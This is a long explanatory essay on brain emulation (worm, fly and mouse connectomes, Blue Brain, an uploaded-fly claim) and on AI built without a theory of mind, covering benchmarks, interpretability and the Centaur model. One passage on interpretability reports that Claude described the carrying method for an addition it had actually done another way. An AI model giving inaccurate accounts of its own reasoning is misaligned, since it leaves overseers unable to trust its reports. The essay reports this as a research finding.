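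BAAIWorm's builders could check only five of their model neurons against electrical recordings. They estimated the properties of the others from these five, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Because they fitted the model to produce this resemblance, it is only a partial test of the model.

In a 2023 experiment, researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry many of these signals.

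The worm C. elegans is evidence that a wiring diagram is not a complete description. People sometimes cite it as proof that a complete description doesn't bring understanding, but it is weaker evidence for that claim. The best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

Machine-learning models can predict some of the worm's activity without explaining it. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how the error fell with more data and estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. These networks receive no data on what the worm senses, so they can't predict what it would do in new surroundings.

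### The fruit fly

The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger, but researchers have made better use of its map. In October 2024 an international group published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced most of the neurons, and people spent the equivalent of 33 working years correcting the tracing.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a very simple model of the whole brain from this map. It treats all 127,400 neurons alike. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. If a neuron's voltage reaches a threshold before it leaks away, that neuron fires too. Other software had predicted which neurons excite their targets and which inhibit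 them. The researchers had to fit only one number, the strength of a single synapse.

Shiu and colleagues used the model to study how a fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the right motor neuron in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only one simulation in a hundred, so the result depended on the real wiring.

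The researchers then tested the model on living flies using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. The model predicted that activating 11 of 106 neuron types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also did, which the model had not predicted.

The model got 91% of 164 tested predictions right. That figure overstates its skill, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. A guess of "no effect" for all 106 neuron types in the screen would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87%, compared with the model's 95%. Excluding the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%.

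The model's best predictions were surprising. Biologists had linked one class of taste neurons, called Ir94e, with attraction to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very high concentrations of sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Shiu and colleagues also used the model to identify a possible mechanism in the circuit for grooming the antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model and in real flies, only the first group activated it strongly. The researchers found three inhibitory neurons that could be blocking the second group, because silencing them in the model removed the block. Nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly, but it goes beyond what a map alone contains because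 it predicts what would happen if part of the circuit were different.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the model can't represent a neuron that works by switching off another neuron's steady inhibition. It also failed with a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides. It leaves out hunger, learning and gap junctions, so it covers some of the fly's reflexes but not its behaviour as a whole.

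Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of some 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. Its builders knew which neurons were connected but not how strong those connections were. They trained the model to detect movement in film clips, and its neurons developed preferences for direction that biologists had already measured in real flies. The builders had supplied what Marr called the computational theory when they decided that this part of the brain is for detecting motion.

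### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of what it presented as a copied fly. The video shows a virtual insect walking around a sandpit looking for banana and stopping to groom itself, beside a moving picture of its brain activity (*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, March 2026). The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" (Mindplex, *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, 2026). Eon Systems (2026) presented the emulation of human brains as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent AI.

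Eon had combined existing models of the brain and the body. The essay's author objected that the virtual fly seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the brain controlled the legs. The author also objected that Eon had not shown the brain activity that a real fly uses to keep track of its direction. There was no scientific paper. Even Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, criticised the claim in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

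In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington deliberately mismatched brain and body by connecting a network based on a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They put an ordinary artificial neural network between the two and trained it by trial and error until the body walked like a real fly. A worm has no legs, so nobody would call the result an uploaded animal. The experiment shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a realistic brain if a trained network connects the brain to the legs.

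The reviewers, whose comments eLife published with the paper, agreed with the warning but wanted a stronger test. A worm's nervous system produces rhythms for crawling, and these might have helped the fly to walk. The researchers had not tried replacing the worm network with a randomly connected one, which would have shown whether the worm network contributed anything.

Zanichelli and colleagues make a distinction that Eon blurred in its claim. They call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. Behaviour alone can't show that a model is an emulation. An experimenter would have to alter matching parts of the model and the animal and check whether both change in the same way, as Shiu and colleagues did for two small circuits.

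### The mouse

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, and no complete map of it exists. The largest detailed map, from a project called MICrONS, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, April 2025) presents the map. The volume holds about 120,000 neurons, and software identified 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had checked over 1,700 of the axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

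The project's main advantage is that it combines wiring and activity from one animal. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that learned from such recordings to predict how the neurons would respond to unfamiliar kinds of images. The network predicts impressively well, but someone would still have to explain how it works.

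The map also produced a finding simple enough to state in a sentence. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. Establishing this required both the wiring and the recordings. The rule describes how the circuit is organised, but not what it computes.

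In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle took the opposite approach and simulated the mouse's whole cortex in much less certain detail. Their model ran on the Fugaku supercomputer and had over 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model divided each neuron into many compartments and tracked the electrical changes in each while the cortex was at rest. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

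The advance was the detail within each cell at this scale, not the number of neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists an earlier simulation with 8 million much simpler neurons, and another with 1.86 billion that took over 41 minutes to simulate one second.

GeekWire reports that the data came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections. The researchers could measure sample cells and the main pathways between regions. But nobody has mapped the whole cortex synapse by synapse, so they had to infer nearly all of the 26 billion individual connections. The simulation shows how a cortex wired this way would behave, which may differ from how any actual mouse's cortex behaves.

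Its makers differed in how much they claimed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called it a technical milestone, and in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese team, called it "only the first step". The Japanese announcement from the University of Electro-Communications (2025) went much further, saying that understanding the brain was becoming literally the same as building it. The 6502 is a counterexample, because Jonas and Kording had a perfect working copy of the chip, yet their analyses did not explain it.

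### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram had made a similar bet twenty years earlier. His publicly funded Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, aimed to build a detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex and eventually of a whole brain. In 2009 he said simulating a human brain was possible within ten years.

Blue Brain's largest recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders had no connectome to copy. They placed 60 cell types at the densities found in real tissue and tuned the cells to match recordings. Then they put synapses where the cells' branches came close together and removed enough to match the number in real tissue. When they stimulated the model to imitate the movement of a whisker, it responded much as a living brain does, to within milliseconds. Silencing some of its neurons also reproduced the results of experiments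 on animals.

The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this method produces only a possible connectome, realistic in its statistics but not measured in any animal. Many different settings of a large model can also produce the same overall activity, so a match with experiments doesn't show that the model works as the brain does. Some of the comparisons relied on data from areas of cortex other than the one the model represented.

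The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in 2013 as a ten-year programme that would cost about a billion euros, and Markram promoted it as a way to simulate the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists, including Pouget, signed the open letter of protest. They thought a simulation of the whole brain was premature, and objected to how the project was run and to its plan to cut research on cognition. After a mediator reported in 2015, the project changed its leadership and moved towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain.

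One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain "failed", which is fair if the standard is Markram's promise of a human brain by 2019. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the project with methods for combining scattered data that later models of the mouse have drawn on. Both projects built their models before anyone had the measurements to check the details, but neither showed that detailed simulation is useless.

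### What emulation still lacks

Those measurements are still the main problem. The *State of Brain Emulation Report* concludes that no model so far does well on all the features an emulation would need, and that some of those features are missing from every model. Two of its five writers, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, build such models themselves, so they have no obvious reason to understate the field's progress.

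Recording lags furthest behind. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. The best result covers about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, but it samples activity a few times a second at most, which is too slow to see individual spikes. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million neurons, little more than 1% of the brain's total. The physics of imaging living tissue will probably prevent full recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future.

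Mapping has no such limit, because researchers can take as long as they like over dead tissue. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing a mouse's neurons would cost about $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest detailed human sample is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of its neurons.

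To emulate a human brain, researchers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from what it looks like. Nobody knows how to do this, or which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how in worms, flies and young fish first, where researchers can measure structure and activity in the same animal and then check a model by disturbing both. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

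Computers can run models much larger than anyone can check. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that handles 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a human brain has. Almost none of those synapses could correspond to connections anyone has traced in a person.

### Matching and explaining

The chip was the closest match in these experiments, but the analyses of it explained very little. The crude model of the fly explained more than simulations with far more detail.

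| Case | What researchers had | What they matched | What they explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 chip | Every part, connection and signal | Behaviour, exactly | Fragments of a design that engineers already knew |
| Worm | Wiring, and activity from about half the neurons | Crawling and movement towards a chemical | Parts of some circuits, but not the whole animal |
| Fly | Wiring of the whole brain | Responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming | How some tastes and touches promote or block an action |
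| Mouse, cubic millimetre | Wiring and activity from one animal | Responses to new images, with a trained network | A rule about which neurons connect |
| Mouse, whole cortex | Sample cells and main pathways | Parts, and a plausible resting state | Little so far |
| Blue Brain | Sample cells and their densities | Some responses to stimulation | Disputed |

The fly is also the best example of a map helping to produce a full explanation. A fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. In the 1990s, theorists studying rats worked out how a circuit could do this. In their model, neurons form a ring, with one for each direction, and each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits those further round. Activity settles into a single bump, whose position on the ring represents the animal's heading. When the animal turns, a second set of neurons passes the activity one step round the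 ring, so the bump moves with the turn.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump moving around a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain. Two years later, researchers used light to start a new bump elsewhere on the ring, and the old one disappeared, as the theory predicts. Detailed maps then showed that the fly has the connections the theory requires, including those that shift the bump to one side. Shiu and colleagues note that a spiking model much like theirs reproduces this behaviour accurately.

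This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels. The task is to add up turns, the procedure is to move a bump around a ring, and biologists can name the neurons that do it. It also predicts what happens when someone interferes with the circuit. But the theory came first, and the map let researchers check it. Jonas and Kording similarly say of brains in general that testing the right structure would be fairly easy if someone could first guess it. For the fly's compass, getting from the guess to the wiring took about twenty-five years, even though the circuit tracks only a single angle.

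## What AI systems built without a theory of the mind show

AI developers have trained systems that write, program and prove theorems without having explanations of language or reasoning like the one biologists have for the fly's compass. These systems are the most direct test of Allen and Greaves's claim that building such software would first require a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

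### How training finds a program

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Recent ones have billions to trillions of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the output, according to *Language models and psychological sciences*. The network represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Many layers then change the list in turn, each doing arithmetic on it and the lists for earlier words. A final step turns the result into probabilities. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

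A training program then runs the network on real text. Suppose a sentence reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 1%. The program measures the error as −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. For each weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. If "Paris" now gets 2%, the error falls to 3.9. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Anything that helps the network predict text lowers the error, so the weights come to encode spelling, grammar, facts about France and some ability to reason. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and use reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can mark.

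The code people write for all this contains no rules of grammar and no theory of reasoning. In Marr's terms, developers specify one overall task, and training finds the smaller tasks that help with it and the procedures for doing them.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI has nearly always advanced this way. He claimed that methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. Chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when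 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later.

Building in knowledge helps at first, and Sutton thinks this is why researchers keep returning to it. But he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks people should program only the methods for discovering them. If he is right, waiting for a theory of cognition would have delayed AI. Whatever training discovers would also be complex, and might be as hard to explain as a mind.

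Within a week, Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved into the design of the networks. His main example was convolution, a method people had to invent, in which a network applies the same small detector at every position in an image so that it need not learn to recognise a cat separately in each corner. Sutton himself mentions that vision networks still use convolution. Language models also depend on human ingenuity, since people invented the arrangement of layers, selected the text and devised the practice tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its leading model, credits "years of research" on training methods.

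A few of the ideas came from studying brains and animals. Convolution goes back to a 1980 design inspired by the visual cortex of cats, and reinforcement learning has roots in psychologists' models of how animals learn from rewards. Brooks's objection therefore shows that computing power wasn't enough by itself. It doesn't support Allen and Greaves's claim, because the builders needed insight into how to make networks learn but didn't need a theory of how people think.

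### What the systems could do by late 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 earlier in 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems between the two tests, so part of the rise may come from those corrections.

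OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Astra scored 98%, so it failed only about one problem and must have solved nearly all the withheld ones.

Results outside tests are harder to dismiss as the product of practice. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude has since passed independent verification. A person and a model produced it together, so it doesn't show what Claude could do alone. Williams also recalls that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI achieved one in July 2025.

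ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives scores for two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

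| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra's reasoning effort makes little difference. This suggests that much of the difficulty in the Standard harness comes from losing track of earlier thinking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding with an older model. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

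ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. But people were far cheaper. The $18,817 spent on the best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, not counting bonuses.

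ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

### What sceptics can still say

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, has long argued that predicting text cannot lead to human-level AI. People and animals build a model of the physical world by watching it and acting in it, and he thinks a system without one can't plan reliably. He has also argued that errors build up as an answer gets longer. If each word has a probability e of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, an answer of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

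The calculation is right, but it assumes that mistakes are irretrievable. A model that checks its work and starts again can recover from a mistake, and long computer-checked proofs would be almost impossible if it couldn't. The argument about world models has also become harder to defend in its general form. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact descriptions of each game, recording where objects were and how they interacted, and used them to plan its moves. But a game with fixed rules is much easier to model than a kitchen, so LeCun may be right about physical work.

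Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's notes partly support him, because they look like algebra. Astra also wrote conventional search programs for particular games when ARC Prize let it run its own code. But nobody built the symbols in, and a trained network produced them when they were useful. Marcus's more recent objection, that no machine far surpasses every human at everything, remains true. It means that the singularity hasn't arrived, which is a much weaker claim than that present methods can't get there. Williams, who calls himself broadly sympathetic to scepticism, thinks a responsible sceptic should stop predicting that deep learning is about to "hit a wall", a phrase from the title of an article by Marcus. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will advance, not the direction.

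A defender of Allen and Greaves can say that whatever AI still lacks is the part that requires brain science. Nobody can disprove this until machines with the missing abilities exist, but predictions about what training can't supply have often been wrong. For example, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people to learn a new game, but Astra overtook people about six months after the test came out.

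### Looking inside a model

The adapter that produced Astra's best score passes along reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. A model's developers, however, can read and change every weight and every activation (the numbers the network computes as it runs). Jonas and Kording had the same access to their microprocessor, but engineers already knew how it worked. Nobody knows in advance how a language model works, so interpretability research tests whether complete access can lead to a new explanation.

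Researchers can sometimes work out how a trained model does a small task. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of components computed the approximate total, and another computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The tracing explained the model's procedure, which is Marr's middle level of explanation, and showed that researchers can't rely on a model's own account instead of examining its internals.

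Gurnee and colleagues attempted a broader study in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel without our awareness. In this theory, we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can read. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

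Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activity that it could put into words. They took the list of numbers h at some middle layer and asked how a tiny change in it would affect the list at the last layer, for the current word and later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(middle layer)

Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. Because J is an average, the list reflects what the model could say in many situations, rather than what it is about to say in one. This method is called the Jacobian lens, and the activity it picks out is called the J-space.

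The J-space does more than prepare words. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The lens showed 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the output. In another, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". Claude then identified the language as French and named the franc as the country's old currency, but when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

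These experiments are good evidence because the researchers changed the mechanism and checked what followed, instead of only measuring a correlation. As with the fly's compass, they also knew what to look for because they had a theory.

Anthropic published the paper alongside responses from several outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the brain version of the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they stress that the division between the J-space and the rest of the model appeared during training without anyone designing it. They also list differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated cells, and the looping activity that sustains a thought in the brain is largely absent. It seems to hold about six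 ideas at once, while estimates for human working memory are three or four. It is also uncertain whether ideas enter it in the sudden, all-or-nothing way that marks conscious perception in people.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, reproduced the main findings on a publicly available model. He was convinced that models have some working memory of this kind, but not by every detail of the description. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others.

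The lens can identify only concepts that have a single word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary. It may return "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Its output is mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and some of it makes no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet say what makes information enter the J-space or predict which tasks will need it. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activity in any layer, so this explanation leaves out most of what the model computes, including whatever keeps it writing in Spanish.

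### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

A language model can also serve as a model of human behavior. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which some 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text and used it to train Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict what each person did next. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on one AI chip.

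Marcel Binz told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2025) that the aim was "to understand the human mind as a whole". Psychological theories usually cover only one kind of behaviour. A theory of how people gamble, for example, does not explain how they plan.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. Its average error, on the same logarithmic scale as in the Paris example, was 0.44, equivalent to giving a probability of about 64% to the choice each person made. The figure was about 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, or gave people three options where similar experiments had offered two. Its results were weaker on logical reasoning, a subject they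 had kept out of the training data. Its error there was 1.65, compared with Llama's 1.92. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, and if they kept its usual five options, giving each option an equal probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately, while in this test the models had to predict the behaviour of people they had not been fitted to.

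Their larger objection is that predicting someone's next choice is different from behaving like that person. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines a hundred times and switches once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch machines if it were used to play the game.

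Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play. In a task where the better of two machines changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the losing machine to the end. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. This test is less conclusive than the others because it compared the models with a simple learning formula rather than with real people. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, and a specialised model both predicted and played better.

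The second result conflicts with what Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, had reported. When they had it play the same task, it won about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The conflict may partly be because Namazova and colleagues looked at the pattern of choices from turn to turn, which can differ from people's even when average winnings match.

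Other critics doubt that even perfect imitation would amount to a theory. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur ignores basic limits of the human mind and behaves implausibly when experimenters give it absurd instructions. According to critics cited in Science (2025), Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can and respond faster. These failures matter because human limits are a large part of what psychologists want to explain, and a theory of memory, for example, has to account for forgetting.

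*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism and could probably fit any data with some regularity in it. Binz and colleagues have a partial answer. Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but only 35% for an artificial player with similar statistics, so its training had evidently made it specific to people. That result still doesn't identify the mechanism. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the possibility that Centaur makes good predictions by an easier method than the thinking the tasks were meant to measure.

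Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, called a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a theory of the mind, and tried to show how the next step might go. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the strategy people were using. According to its description, people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases, people often followed a more reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. Combining the two considerations gave a rule that people can read and that predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

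This example is the best reply to the critics because it ends with an explanation. But the example is small, and the explanation is in the rule. Centaur was useful for showing how much was left to explain.

### What a match with brain recordings shows

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans of people making decisions and reading sentences. In such comparisons, researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict brain activity, then test it on recordings they had set aside. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better after its training on human choices than before, though Centaur itself had never been trained on brain data. The researchers included a network of the same design with random weights, to see how well the design alone would predict the scans.

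A correlation between a model's activity and the brain's shows that the model contains information about what the brain is doing, but not that the two use it in the same way. Suppose one cash register adds by carrying digits and another looks up totals in a huge table. Both must keep track of the running total, so the activity in one would predict the activity in the other very well. A real correlation can also be small. If it is 0.3, the model accounts for only 9% of the variation. And two systems that read the same sentence may both respond to something as simple as its length.

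*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that inferring human-like thought from a system's human-like results assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. But functionalists can also reject the inference, because two cash registers can produce the same totals by different procedures. Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips similarly say in the title of a 2026 article that explaining how people predict words "requires more than machine estimated probabilities" (listed in University of Maryland, *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs*, 2026).

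The stronger test, as with emulations, is to change matching parts of the model and the brain. Researchers can make such changes in the model but not yet in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache call replacing one concept with another in the J-space "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists".

### Whether AI could do the explaining

If people can't explain the brain unaided, AI might explain it for them or help them do so. AI already does much of the measuring. Software traced most of the neurons in the fly's connectome, and trained networks predict how a mouse's neurons will respond to new images. These results give researchers more to explain, or a faster way to test ideas.

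Proposing the idea is the harder part, and in one documented case a language model, DeepSeek-R1, did so with its rule about expert ratings. Wulff (2025) argues that language models could also help unite cognitive science, where different schools use vague verbal theories and often give several names to the same thing. Wulff is one of Centaur's makers, and the argument is mostly about what the models might do.

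Studying a trained model can also give researchers ideas about what to look for in the brain. In Claude, concepts in the J-space share the same units with everything else the model is processing. Dehaene and Naccache originally predicted that the brain would use special cells for its workspace. They still think that likely, but they now want researchers to check recordings from the prefrontal cortex for a shared code like Claude's. If researchers found one, work on an artificial network would have helped correct a theory of the human brain, but nobody has reported that result yet.

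AI's success in mathematics is a limited guide to how soon it might explain the brain. A computer can check a proof on its own, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. But testing a theory of how the human brain produces thought requires measuring a brain, and researchers can record only a tiny fraction of its neurons at once.
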